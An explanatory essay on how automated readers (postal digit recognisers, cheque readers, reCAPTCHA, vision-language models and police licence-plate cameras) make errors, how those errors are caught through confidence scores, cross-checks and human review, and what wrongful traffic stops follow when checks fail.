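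Bad cuts probably explain some of these confident mistakes. In one example, the software split a handwritten 4 into two pieces and read them as a 6 and a 1. The second piece was a plain vertical stroke that looked like a 1, so nothing in its shape indicated a mistake. Garris and Wilson also trained a second neural network to decide which answers to reject, using the first network's scores for all ten digits, but it did no better than the simple threshold. They concluded that a useful second check would need information that hadn't already passed through the classifier, such as features of the original image.

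Error rates for single digits also understate how often a whole ZIP code or amount fails. If each accepted digit is 99% likely to be right and the errors are independent, a five-digit ZIP code is wrong about one time in twenty. If the machine rejects 32% of digits at random, only about 15% of codes have no digit rejected. The true share would be higher because bad digits tend to come from the same bad handwriting, but these figures show why postal and banking systems judge a whole address or amount at once.

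The first test also showed how much a system's accuracy depends on whose handwriting it was trained on. Most of the participants trained their programs on the writing of 2,100 census workers, but the test digits came from 500 high-school students. When NIST trained a simple classifier on the census workers' digits, it misread 1.7% of digits by other census workers and 6.8% of the students'. Training it on the students' digits instead gave error rates of 3.5% and 3.8% for the same two groups. Among other differences, the students wrote far more sevens with a bar through the stem. Kodak reduced its error rate from 4.7% to 4.1% just by adding barred sevens to its training data.

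In NIST's second test, which used census answers about jobs, the best program got about 40% of the answers wrong, against 8.5% for the census's own typists. In *The Second Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference* (1994), Geist, Wilkinson and colleagues calculated how accurate the two would have been together. They kept the program's answers for the 40% of cases where it was most confident, 3.6% of which were wrong, and used the typists' answers for the rest. This combination got 8.34% of the answers wrong, compared with 8.58% for the typists alone, and could have saved two-fifths of the typing.

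But the combination and the typists made different mistakes. The combination got 96 answers wrong that the typists had right, and the typists got 116 wrong that it had right. Some errors would not affect the census results. The scoring counted "drives the trucks" as an error if the form had "drives the truck", although the census would put both in the same occupation. The programs also corrected their readings against lists of likely answers. A longer list covers more of what people write but contains more near-matches, so a program can turn a bad reading into a wrong answer that looks sensible. Language models can make the same kind of mistake when they read documents.

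### When a cheque reader pays for itself

Cheques were an easier task for the machines, because the amount on a cheque follows strict rules. In the 1990s one bank judged that an automatic reader would break even if it read half of all cheques, with less than 1% misread and the rest going to people. The bank fixed an error limit and asked how many cheques the machine could read within it, rather than assigning a cost to each error as Chow's rule requires.

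A reader that AT&T researchers developed was one of the first to reach that level on a realistic mixture of business and personal cheques. A later version did much better on 646 business cheques with printed amounts:

| | Read correctly | Rejected | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even point | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Earlier system | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| Later system | 82% | 17% | 1% |

The designers used all of the improvement to reduce rejections. Out of a million such cheques, the later system would send 170,000 to people instead of 310,000, but both systems would misread about 10,000. That one per cent error rate is based on only six or seven misread cheques out of 646, so the true rate could easily have been half or twice as high. NCR, which made banking equipment, built the reader into its machines. American banks began using it in June 1996, and within about two years it was reading millions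 of cheques a day.

The reader first looked for places where the amount might be written. This was easy on personal cheques, where the position is standard, but hard on business cheques, which also carry dates, cheque numbers and sometimes a "not to exceed" amount. It then cut each candidate into pieces of ink, tried different ways of grouping the pieces into characters, and scored every possible reading. One of its categories was for marks that were not characters, such as smudges and half digits. Finally, it discarded any reading that broke the rules for writing an amount and chose the best one left.

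The cheque reader's confidence score depended on how much better the best reading fitted the ink than the alternatives did. If $50.00 fitted well and nothing else came close, the score was high, but if $80.00 fitted almost as well, the score was low and the cheque went to a person. The fit of the best reading alone would have been a poor guide, because a long amount in untidy handwriting fits worse than a short printed one even when the reading is certain.

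A cheque also offers a way to catch errors, because the payer writes the amount in both figures and words. The AT&T reader began with the figures alone, for simplicity and speed, but a bank that reads both can send a cheque to a person whenever they disagree. Geist and colleagues expected machines to handle the words on a cheque better than the census answers, because they come from a much smaller vocabulary. Errors in the figures and words are also fairly independent. A smudge that turns a 1 into a 7 is unlikely to turn "one" into "seven", although a payer who is confused about the amount may write it wrongly both times.

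Deposit slips provide another check. If a shop pays in three cheques with a slip totalling $640, but the machine's readings add up to $1,180, one of the four numbers is wrong and a clerk can find it. A mistake that gets past this check will appear on somebody's bank statement, and the bank can correct the balance. Some misreadings cost more than others, but a 1% error rate doesn't distinguish a $15 cheque processed as $16 from a $1,000 cheque processed as $7,000. It therefore makes sense for a bank to demand a higher confidence score for larger amounts.

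### Borrowing ten seconds from strangers

Unlike cheques, old books and newspapers have no account holder who might report a misreading. Their ink is often faded and their pages yellowed, and ordinary character recognition fails on about a fifth of the words in such print. Professional typists can exceed 99% accuracy, usually by having two people type the same text and then resolving the differences, but this is too expensive for most documents.

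In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues describe a cheaper source of reviewers. Websites already asked visitors to prove they were human by typing distorted characters, in puzzles called CAPTCHAs. People solved more than 100 million of these a day, and the answers had no further use. reCAPTCHA replaced the random characters with words that machines had failed to read.

Two recognition programs first read each scanned page. If their readings of a word differed, or if the word wasn't in an English dictionary, the system marked it as suspicious. It marked about a quarter of the words in a typical book, and at least one program had misread 96% of those. The system then distorted the suspicious word further and showed it to a visitor, in random order, with a control word whose correct reading was already on record. A visitor who got the control word right was probably human and paying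 attention, so the system recorded the other answer as a plausible reading.

Each visitor's reading of a word counted as one vote and each program's as half a vote, and a spelling needed two and a half votes to win. Two visitors could settle a word if they agreed with each other and with one of the programs. If neither program had the same reading, it took three visitors. About 68% of the words needed only two visitors, while 4% needed six or more or were unreadable. Visitors never saw the programs' readings, which ruled out automation bias.

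Von Ahn and colleagues tested reCAPTCHA on fifty *New York Times* articles from between 1860 and 1970, containing 24,080 words. It got 216 words wrong, an accuracy of 99.1%. One of the recognition programs on its own got 3,976 wrong, an accuracy of 83.5%. The professional transcripts used as the answer key had 189 errors before the researchers corrected them, so anonymous visitors who saw one word at a time did nearly as well as paid typists who had the whole article.

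The two programs' errors were far from independent. Both programs misread 7.3% of the words, but the figure would have been under 3% if their errors had been unrelated and the second program was about as accurate as the first. Comparing them still worked because programs that misread the same word usually misread it differently, and any disagreement sends the word to people. Both programs were right on 99.74% of the words that the system didn't mark as suspicious.

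Most of the remaining errors came from the way the programs divided the page into words. Sometimes both programs missed a word, or several in a row. That left nothing to compare and no image to show a visitor, so having more people vote could not fix the error.

Despite the extra work, visitors solved a reCAPTCHA about as quickly as an ordinary puzzle, averaging 13.1 seconds against 13.5 in a test with two groups of 1,000 people. In its first year the system deciphered more than 440 million words. By then it was handling four million a day, and von Ahn and colleagues estimate that matching that rate by conventional transcription would have taken more than 1,500 full-time typists.

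### Why the failures were cheap

In all three systems, most failures were obvious before they could do any harm. A letter without a delivery barcode stays in the plant, and a cheque without an amount can't clear. When a wrong answer did get through, someone could usually go back to the original envelope, cheque or scanned page. A wrong word in a digitized newspaper may go unnoticed for years, but it does little damage beyond spoiling a search.

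Reviews also took only seconds, because people recognise most characters without thinking, but unclear ones take longer. When NIST asked a technician to classify single digits and skip any that weren't immediately clear, he skipped 3.3% and misread 0.28% of the rest. When he could spend as long as he liked on the skipped digits, he left only 0.56% unanswered, but his error rate on everything he had answered rose to 0.45%. In another experiment that Geist and colleagues mention, people asked to weigh up every possibility for the 360 hardest digits in a set of 17,000 took between two and three minutes over each. A sorting plant can't spend that long on a digit, so its keyers need to be allowed to give up on the ones they can't read quickly.

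Human review had a further use, because a person's answer to a hard image is also a labelled example. The developers of the cheque reader trained it partly on characters that software had cut from real cheques and people had labelled. Keyers in Salt Lake City have tagged images for USPS's AI systems. In reCAPTCHA, if the first three visitors gave the same answer for a word and it differed from both programs' answers, the word became a control word for later visitors, so the supply of test questions grew with use.

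Such examples are a biased sample, however, because they come from images that the machine rated as doubtful. Training on them helps little with images that it misreads with high confidence. To collect those examples too, an operator has to pay people to check some of the answers that the machine has already accepted.

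## What changes when a language model reads the document?

The machines in sorting offices and banks recognised characters and then used a list of streets, or the rules for writing an amount, to choose between possible readings. Many companies now give their documents to a vision-language model, a program that takes in an image and produces text. The model divides the page image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It then writes the transcription one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the patches and the text it has already written to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and it usually adds the most probable one.

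Suppose an invoice says that payment is due within 30 days, and a coffee stain covers half of the 3. Invoices with 30-day terms are common in the model's training text, so the preceding words make "30" likely, and the visible half of the 3 makes it more likely. Using context this way helps language models read print that older programs could not read. But if the invoice had said 80 days instead, the model might still write "30", and nothing in the transcription would look wrong.

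Older programs tend to make errors that are easier to notice than a language model's. They may turn "problem" into "prob1em", which any spelling checker will flag, whereas a language model is more likely to substitute a different real word. In one example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), a model read a scrambled "repeated" as "expected". A model can also produce a readable sentence when it fails completely. *CHURRO* (2025) describes a model that couldn't transcribe an eighteenth-century Dutch letter and wrote "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"). Names, dates and amounts are especially risky because a wrong one can still make sense, as almost any surname does after "Dear Mr".

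### Clean pages and damaged ones

The best systems make very few errors on clean English print. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on 500 single-page English documents of about 600 words each. The best, a small model called LightOnOCR-2, had a word error rate of 0.14%, or less than one error a page. Tesseract, a traditional program, made about two errors a page. The gap was much wider in Korean, where the best model got 4% of words wrong and Tesseract 40%. Handwriting is still difficult. The best of 18 models scored 71.85% on *WildHandBench* (2026), which covers handwritten text, tables and formulas.

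A low median error rate can hide severe failures on some pages. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) compared 17 programs on 175 pages of mostly typed documents from Uruguay's military dictatorship, scanned from poor microfilm. They used only models that run locally, because the archive is sensitive. On the median page, the best language model got 1.72% of characters wrong, while docTR, the best traditional program, got 5.74%. But the language model's mean error rate was 11.17%, slightly worse than docTR's 10.23%. Language models sometimes skipped large parts of a page or kept repeating the same words, and a few such pages can raise the mean a great deal.

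An operator can detect those failures by checking the length of the output. Invented names are much harder to find. The models added people to lists of names and replaced one person or country with another, often where the print was clear. On a page of 2,000 characters, a wrong eight-letter surname adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the error rate, but in an archive that people use to identify victims, it could point to the wrong person. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so an operator can't use their study to estimate how often they occur.

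Instructing a model to flag text it can't read doesn't reliably work. Models in the Uruguayan test were told to mark unreadable text as illegible and invent nothing, but most still produced plausible words for a patch with no recoverable text. Some newer models do decline. In *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of barely legible text, GPT-6 Astra returned an empty answer, which amounts to a rejection, for 7.4% of the video frames with the smallest lettering. Training may also help. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) describes a small model, trained not to guess at illegible text, that beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points on degraded identity cards, invoices and prescriptions.

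### When the page itself looks wrong

A language model can also misread legible text if the text is unusual. Lee and colleagues scrambled the inner letters of about 7% of the words in their English documents, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", and printed the result clearly. A correct transcription had to reproduce the scrambled words.

| System | Scrambled words it got wrong | Share of those errors that restored the original word |
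|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27% |
| olmOCR-2 | 4.81% | 59% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that olmOCR-2 silently corrected just under 3% of the scrambled words. Scrambling some words also caused errors in the others. Qwen3.5-4B got 0.35% of words wrong on clean pages, but 2.18% of the unaltered words on scrambled pages. Gemini 3 Flash had the same error rate on clean pages and hardly got worse on scrambled ones, so an operator can't decide which of the two to buy by testing them only on clean documents.

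Telling a model not to correct anything helped somewhat. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the instruction roughly halved the extra errors that scrambling caused, from 2.04 percentage points to 1.07, but raised the error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. Based on those figures, the instruction lowers the overall error rate only if more than about two pages in five are as badly scrambled as the test pages.

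Account numbers and product codes are unusual text too, since their digits can't be predicted from the surrounding words. Lee and colleagues had systems find ten-character product codes in 150 real documents. The median score was 69 out of 100 for models that worked directly from the page image, and 93.5 when a dedicated text-recognition system transcribed the page first and a language model then picked out the codes.

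### Substitutes for a confidence score

Older recognition systems give a confidence score with each answer, but a language model's transcription is only text. Operators have tried several substitutes for that score. A common way to compare them is to measure how often a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

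In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested GPT-4o on 267 invoice fields, such as dates and totals, and the model got 27% of them wrong. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Singapore bank OCBC tested two newer models on two sets of invoices and a set of advertising order forms.

| Signal | GPT-4o on invoices | Two newer models on three sets of documents |
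|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.71 | not reported |
| Confidence the model states | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.74 |
| Agreement among five readings by the same model | 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.73 |
| Trained combination of many signals | 0.93 | 0.91 or more |

As a language model writes, it calculates a probability for each token, which measures how strongly it favoured that piece of text. These probabilities are a poor guide to mistakes that lie outside the text itself. For example, if the model copies the buyer's name perfectly into the seller field, every token may have a high probability. Taking a simple average of the probabilities also discards information. When Kumar trained a classifier on the lowest probability, the spread and similar figures, the result rose from 0.71 to 0.88.

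Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. It is the easiest signal to obtain but among the weakest. In one of the bank's examples, a model confused the sender of an invoice with the recipient and stated 95% confidence. If the bank had relied on stated confidence to keep errors to at most 10% of the fields it accepted, it could have accepted no more than 7% of all fields.

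Results from other tasks don't carry over. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, had two small models choose the name of a photographed dish from four options. For one of them, token probability usually scored above 0.9, far better than on invoices, while stated confidence was often no better than chance. In very dark photographs, that model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but both signals barely changed.

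Having the same model read a document several times reveals only the errors that change between readings. A model that mistakes the printing date for the invoice date may do so all five times, so the operator pays for five readings and still misses the error. Two different models are less likely to make the same mistake. For *Consensus Entropy* (2025), Zhang, Liang and colleagues had people grade transcriptions of 1,000 real PDF pages, then tried to predict the grades automatically. Comparing a transcription with a second model's own reading scored 48 to 51 out of 100, while asking the second model to judge the transcription scored 36 to 40. The models were older ones, and even the better method was far from reliable.

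Models also share errors, as earlier character readers did. For *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026), Cheng, Wu and Chang generated 781 pictures of signs and labels with deliberate misspellings, and the 15 models they tested "corrected" between 8% and 59% of them. When two models correct the same sign, they produce the same wrong word, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error. Ambiguous print can also lead models to make the same mistake. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a study of a historical directory, the accent on the surname Douvillé looked like a speck of dirt, and two models left it out.

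Comparing models is probably better at catching inventions, since different models invented different words where the Uruguayan pages had no readable text. To catch corrections, it could be better to compare a language model's output with a traditional program's, since neither of the two traditional programs that Lee and colleagues tested restored any scrambled words. Kumar's results support this. Signals from a traditional program alone scored 0.90, higher than any other single group of signals.

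Combining signals works best for deciding which fields to accept. The bank's system uses the sharpness of the print, a traditional program's reading, a second model's answer, and whether the value is where similar documents usually have it. With errors limited to 10%, it could accept 49% of the fields on real invoices. With a limit of 5%, still far too high for payments, it could accept only 28%. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy with 80% of fields accepted, but that can't be right, because only 73% of the fields were correct. Even if the system accepted every correct field, its accuracy would be at most 92%.

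### Checks that don't depend on the model

Some checks use facts about the document that didn't come from any system reading it. An IBAN, or international bank account number, includes two check digits. To test one, software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (10 for A, 11 for B and so on) and divides the result by 97. If the remainder isn't 1, the IBAN is wrong. This catches any error in a single digit and about 99% of numbers made up at random. It doesn't catch a valid IBAN for the wrong account, such as the buyer's, printed elsewhere on the page.

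Totals can be used to check an invoice, as they are on a deposit slip. The lines should add up to the net amount, and net plus tax to the total. But a language model that misreads a line could write a total that fits its misreading instead of the total on the page, and the check would then miss the error. Reading each amount from a separate crop of the image should reduce that risk. Cheng and colleagues report that in the test with misspelt signs, cropping the picture to the sign cut GPT-5.2's corrections from 30% to 6%.

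The operator can also look up a value in the company's records, such as its list of suppliers or open orders. The lookup should require an exact match and send any value without one to a person. Software that accepts the nearest entry can replace a harmless misspelling with the name of the wrong supplier.

These checks help only when a document contains information they can verify. Jin and colleagues found that such checks added little in their tests, because the wrong values were correctly formatted and the documents had no numbers with check digits. They expect the checks to be more useful for trade orders, which contain such numbers.

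### One invoice, two errors

Suppose Hartwell Joinery sends a customer an invoice for three items costing £1,240.00, £386.50 and £95.00. The net amount is £1,721.50, tax at 20% is £344.30, and the total is £2,065.80. The customer's language model makes two mistakes:

| Field | On the page | Model's reading | What the totals show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second item | £386.50 | £336.50 | Items add up to £1,671.50 instead of £1,721.50 |
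| Payee | Hartwell Joinery | Hartnell Joinery | Nothing |

The £50 difference stops the payment. It also helps the clerk find the error, since it suggests that a digit in the tens column is off by five, and a 3 is easily confused with an 8. The clerk corrects the amount, the sums now work, and the invoice looks ready to pay.

The name is still wrong, but an exact lookup will catch the error if the customer has no supplier called Hartnell Joinery. If both Hartnell and Hartwell are on the list and the payment software finds the bank details by name, £2,065.80 goes to the wrong joiner. To prevent this, the software has to check the fields against each other. The IBAN and order number on the invoice both belong to Hartwell, so either would reveal the mismatch. Showing the clerk the printed name beside the model's reading would also help, because a clerk who sees only "Hartnell Joinery" has no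 reason to doubt it.

### Fewer errors that are harder to find

A more accurate reader lets fewer errors escape if it cuts the number of errors by a larger factor than it raises the share that checks miss. Suppose an older reader gets 400 payee names wrong on 10,000 invoices. Most are garbled, so checks catch 90% and 40 escape. A language model gets only 50 wrong, but these look plausible, so the same checks catch just 40% and 30 escape. Each error is six times as likely to escape, but there are only an eighth as many. The company is better off with the language model as long as it makes fewer than about 67 errors, the number at which 40 would escape.

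That comparison treats all uncaught errors alike, although a garbled name may only delay a payment, while a plausible but wrong name can send it to the wrong firm. It also assumes that clerks stay equally alert when errors become rare.

The kind of error also matters for medieval English court records. Only a few dozen scholars can read them, and difficult passages take around five minutes a line. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that gets 79% of the words right, or 88% after Gemini corrects its output. The researchers also tried TrOCR, which generates text much as a language model does. It got about as many words right as their program, but it guessed too readily, which made it harder for people to work out the correct reading when it was wrong. A historian searching millions of pages for a lawsuit is probably still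 better off with the more accurate text from Gemini, because they can check the original before relying on it. A student who can't read the script can't check the original, and a few plausible errors may do them more harm than many obvious ones.

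## Why can a plate reader be accurate and most of its alerts wrong?

Few of the vehicles that police plate readers scan are wanted, so even a small share of misreadings can produce more false alerts than true ones. The harm from false alerts depends mostly on what officers check before they stop a car.

### From camera to traffic stop

A camera photographs a passing car, and software finds the plate and reads its characters. A computer then compares the reading with a hot list, a database of plates police are looking for because of a theft, another crime or a missing person. If the reading matches a plate on the list, the system sends an alert, which an officer should check before stopping anyone.

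The check needs two parts. An officer can catch a misread plate by looking at the car. But the camera may have read the plate correctly and matched it to an outdated record, so someone also has to ask the agency that listed the car whether the car is still wanted.

In the procedure described by the Roseville Police Department in California, a dispatcher compares the plate reader's photograph with the listed plate and contacts the agency that listed it. If the plate appears to match, officers look for the car, compare its plate with the listed one, and read the number back to the dispatcher. They may stop the car only after the department has confirmed that the criminal violation is still active.

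Toll roads use similar cameras but have more time to correct mistakes. When the software has low confidence in a reading, the image goes to a clerk, who can check it the next day. In an invented example, a toll road photographs 1,000,000 cars and the software misreads 5% of the plates. If 45,000 of the 50,000 misreadings have low confidence scores and clerks correct them all, at most 5,000 wrong bills go out, and the company can cancel those when drivers complain. At $10 each, the complaints cost the company at most $50,000, or five cents per car photographed.

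A toll company bills every car, so any misread plate can lead to a wrong bill, whereas most plates misread by police cameras match nothing on the hot list. But the police can't undo a stop at gunpoint the way a toll company can cancel a bill, and they have less time to check the reading because the car is driving away.

### A dozen false alerts in a million readings

Suppose police cameras read 1,000,000 plates, and five of them belong to wanted cars. The software misreads 5% of plates, and one misreading in 4,000 produces a number on the hot list. These figures are illustrative too. They give:

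- misread plates: 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000
- false alerts: 50,000 / 4,000 = 12.5
- true alerts: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

The software reads 95% of plates correctly and raises a false alert for only one car in 80,000. Officers still get about 12 false alerts and 5 true ones, so more than 70% of the alerts are wrong.

In general, if the cameras make *N* readings, *W* of them of wanted cars, *e* is the share of plates misread and *q* is the chance that a misreading lands on the list, then

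share of alerts that are wrong = *N* × *e* × *q* / (*N* × *e* × *q* + *W* × (1 − *e*)).

Changing one figure at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Change to the example | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 4.75 | 72% |
| Software misreads 1% of plates instead of 5% | 2.5 | 4.95 | 34% |
| 50 wanted cars pass instead of 5 | 12.5 | 47.5 | 21% |
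| Hot list is twice as long, but no more wanted cars pass | 25 | 4.75 | 84% |

Software that makes a fifth as many mistakes would still leave a third of the alerts wrong. Moving the cameras to a road that stolen cars often use would reduce the share of wrong alerts more, even with the original software. Adding old records or cars stolen a thousand miles away to the list increases that share, because each extra entry is another plate number that a misreading can match.

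A police department therefore can't work out from a supplier's accuracy figure how many of its alerts will be right. It may also be unclear what the figure measures. Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, claims that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates and make more than 20 billion readings a month, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The institute, a legal group that represents residents suing two cities over their cameras, points out that these figures imply well over a billion inaccurate readings a month. Nearly all of those would match nothing on a hot list and do no harm.

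Flock has also claimed to read more than 96% of *characters* correctly in optimal conditions. This is probably worse than reading 93% of plates correctly, because one wrong character makes the whole plate wrong. If errors are independent, software that reads 96% of characters correctly gets all seven characters of a California plate right only 0.96⁷, or 75%, of the time. To get 93% of plates right, it would need to read about 99% of characters correctly.

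### Two alerts a day in Roseville

The Roseville Police Department is unusual in having counted its plate readers' misreads. Flock's cameras sent it 1,427 alerts for stolen vehicles or vehicles linked to felonies. The department found that 1,011 of them (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct matches. It says none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*, which quotes an investigation by Business Insider. The software misread 2s as 3s and Ns as Vs. It also repeatedly confused an 8 with a 9 on one resident's plate, so the same innocent driver kept setting off alerts.

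A Flock spokeswoman blamed the installation, telling Business Insider that Roseville had older equipment and that its cameras were higher and farther from traffic than the company recommends. The city had also asked for cameras that photograph only the backs of cars, to avoid recording faces. Flock said performance had since improved significantly, but the police disputed this.

Flock may well be right that Roseville's cameras misread more plates than most. But as the example of the million readings shows, software doesn't have to be terrible for 71% of its alerts to be false, and a city with better cameras could still get many false alerts. The 71% is a share of alerts, not of all plates read. A correct reading of an ordinary car produces no alert, so the figure leaves out nearly everything the software got right.

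The absence of wrongful stops is good evidence that the checks work, but the police are reporting on themselves. Some of the false alerts probably came to nothing because the car had gone or no officer was free, rather than because anyone spotted the mistake. Even if officers had fully checked all 1,011, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about three in a thousand. There were only about two alerts a day, so a dispatcher had time to look at each picture and make a phone call.

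The checks did not help when the cameras failed to raise an alert. Techdirt reports that in at least two cases, criminal suspects drove through the network without the cameras getting a usable picture of their plates.

Repeated false alarms can also cause new misses. Roseville's officers have learned to ignore alerts for the resident with the 8 and the 9, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. If a thief took that car, or the vehicle with the similar plate drove past, officers might ignore a true alert.

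### When the camera is right and the list is wrong

Some of the cars in Roseville's 416 correct matches may not have been wanted. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) shows why. It covers August and September 2025, when the Los Angeles police's automatic licence plate reader (ALPR) cameras made 210.6 million readings. Police cars received about 50,180 alerts, concerning 5,911 different plates. Officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles as a result. In 161 other cases, they confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly but found that the vehicle was not stolen.

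That is nearly one mistaken record for every two recoveries. Better cameras would not have prevented any of these mistakes, nor would comparing the plate with the photograph, because the two matched. One cause the inspector general mentions is delay in updating records, which can leave a plate on the list after police have recovered the car.

The alert figures come only from an application made by Axon, whose cameras are in about 1,500 police cars. They don't cover Flock's and Motorola's pole-mounted cameras, or the results of alerts from Motorola's roof cameras. But the 210.6 million readings come from the department's cameras generally, so dividing the alerts by the readings would be misleading.

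The record of what officers did is also poor. For 4,575 alerts, it shows a correct match and no action. The application enters "no action taken" by default if an officer chooses nothing, so some of those officers may have acted without recording it. Another 1,182 alerts have entries that don't fit what happened, often because several police cars responded to the same incident and each recorded a result. The inspector general concludes that the data can't be a complete or accurate measure of what officers did. The 161 and 337 are evidence that bad records are common, but they don't give a reliable error rate. The review also doesn't report how many of the 161 drivers police stopped.

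An outdated record led police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, to surround a car on a motorway with guns drawn in August 2026. A Flock camera had linked the car to a homicide in Milwaukee. According to FOX6 News' *Flock system mix-up leads to guns-drawn Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person*, the Milwaukee police no longer wanted the car, but their staff had failed to remove the alert. Brookfield's officers learned this when they called Milwaukee, and they let the people go. Calling before the stop would have prevented it. The driver, Amber Newell, said that Milwaukee officers had stopped her at gunpoint earlier that week.

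Expiry dates would limit the damage from forgotten records. Plates that Roseville's police add by hand expire after 30 days, and plates that the Los Angeles police add to their own list expire after three days. But entries in California's state database stay until the agency that made them removes them. With a short expiry date, police will miss some cars they still want unless someone renews the entry.

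Bad data is probably a larger cause of wrongful stops than misreading. By July 2026, the Institute for Justice had found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which fixed plate cameras led police to innocent people. It attributed about a third of the mistakes to the machine and the rest to human errors, such as entering the wrong plate or misinterpreting an alert. The tally comes from news reports and court records, so it will overrepresent dramatic cases and miss many quiet ones. But regular reports from Oak Park, Illinois, support the same conclusion. In a typical period, police there released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the stops that followed a Flock alert.

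### Looser matches

Police can also cause false alerts by searching for only part of a plate, or for more than one version of it. At the end of June 2026, officers in four police cars stopped Joel Feder, a motoring journalist who was trying out a Range Rover in Plymouth, Minnesota. Its New Jersey manufacturer's plate was 34 10 DTM, with the 10 in smaller characters. CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen* reports that police in California had recorded a stolen plate incompletely, as 34 DTM. The full number was 34 03 DTM, according to Feder's account, quoted in Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026).

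Without its two small digits, the record could describe any of the hundred plates from 34 00 DTM to 34 99 DTM. Feder says that the camera software ignored the small digits too, so the incomplete reading matched the incomplete record exactly. If only one of them had left out the digits, the two might not have matched. An officer who compared the car with the alert could have seen the extra 10 on the car's plate, but could not have told from the alert whether the plate in the record also had it.

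The Institute for Justice found cases in which police entered several variations of the same plate, partly to allow for the cameras' mistakes. If a camera often reads the letter O as a zero, listing both versions makes the system less likely to miss the wanted car, but the second version may be somebody else's plate. *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Colorado driver whom police stopped repeatedly because a warrant was on file under both the letter and the number, and no agency could correct it.

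Officers can't catch such an entry with the best check against misreadings, which is to compare the plate on the car with the number on the screen. The camera has read the innocent car's plate correctly, so the two match. A safer design would mark the second version as a guess, so that officers would know to find out which plate the police wanted before acting.

Searches without a plate number are even less specific. In November 2025, San Diego police searched by make, model and colour for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime, and arrested the three people in it. One of them spent nearly a month in jail.

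### Stops that a check should have prevented

In most of those cases, no one could have found the mistake by looking at the plate, but in others a glance would have been enough. The best-documented example happened in San Francisco at about 11:15 pm on 30 March 2009. *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014), a federal appeals court opinion, describes the events step by step.

Denise Green was driving a burgundy Lexus with the plate 5SOW350. A camera on a police car read it as 5SOW750, which was on the hot list. San Francisco trained its officers to confirm a plate by eye, and then confirm that it was wanted, before making a stop. The photograph was too dark and blurred to read, and the officers in the camera car couldn't see the plate. They had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the number to their dispatcher in case someone else could act on it. The dispatcher confirmed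 that 5SOW750 was wanted and added that it belonged to a grey GMC truck.

That second step could not have exposed the misreading. The system had raised the alert because 5SOW750 was on the list, so looking up 5SOW750 was bound to find it there. To catch a misreading, someone has to look up the number on the car instead of the number from the camera.

A sergeant nearby heard the radio traffic and saw Green's car. He noticed that the first three characters of the plate matched but didn't read the rest, even while he was behind the car at a red light, so he missed the error in the fifth. If one character out of seven is misread, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, checking only the first three misses the mistake four times out of seven.

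The sergeant called for help and made what police call a high-risk stop. At least four officers pointed guns at Green, who is black and was 47 at the time, and the sergeant handcuffed her on her knees. When he finally looked up her full plate, he found that the Lexus was hers. He later admitted that he would have had no grounds for the stop if he had read the whole plate.

Each officer could believe that the check was somebody else's job. San Francisco argued that the officers in the camera car were responsible for it, but the city had no written policy saying so. The trial judge thought the sergeant could reasonably assume that those officers had confirmed the plate, since they hadn't said otherwise. The appeals court held that this didn't settle the case and that a jury should decide whether the stop was lawful, whether it amounted to an arrest without sufficient cause, and whether the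 officers used excessive force.

The city didn't dispute that an unconfirmed alert is not enough to justify a stop. But Sessions notes in the opinion that if the first officers had looked at the plate and misread it too, the sergeant could reasonably have relied on their word. The driver would then have suffered just as much but had a weaker case.

The wanted vehicle was a truck, not a Lexus, which was another missed warning. The city's lawyers argued that the mismatch suggested a further crime, since thieves put stolen plates on other cars. This does happen. During the two months of the inspector general's review, the Los Angeles police recovered 24 stolen plates from vehicles that nobody had reported stolen. A mismatch can therefore mean either a misreading or a stolen plate, and reading the plate again would have shown which it was in seconds.

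A rule that officers must check the plate by eye doesn't help if an officer ignores it. In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a Flock camera misread a 7 as a 2 and linked Brandon Upchurch's truck to a stolen vehicle. Officers ordered him out of the truck and, as he walked away, ordered him to the ground. When he refused, they released a dog, which bit him. He went to hospital and then to jail, charged with resisting arrest and obstructing official business. WTOL's *Toledo police say investigation into K-9 use during traffic stop* reports that the department reprimanded the officer who used the dog for failing to check the plate, but found that using the dog was within its rules. The harm from the misread depended partly on how an innocent man reacted to being stopped.

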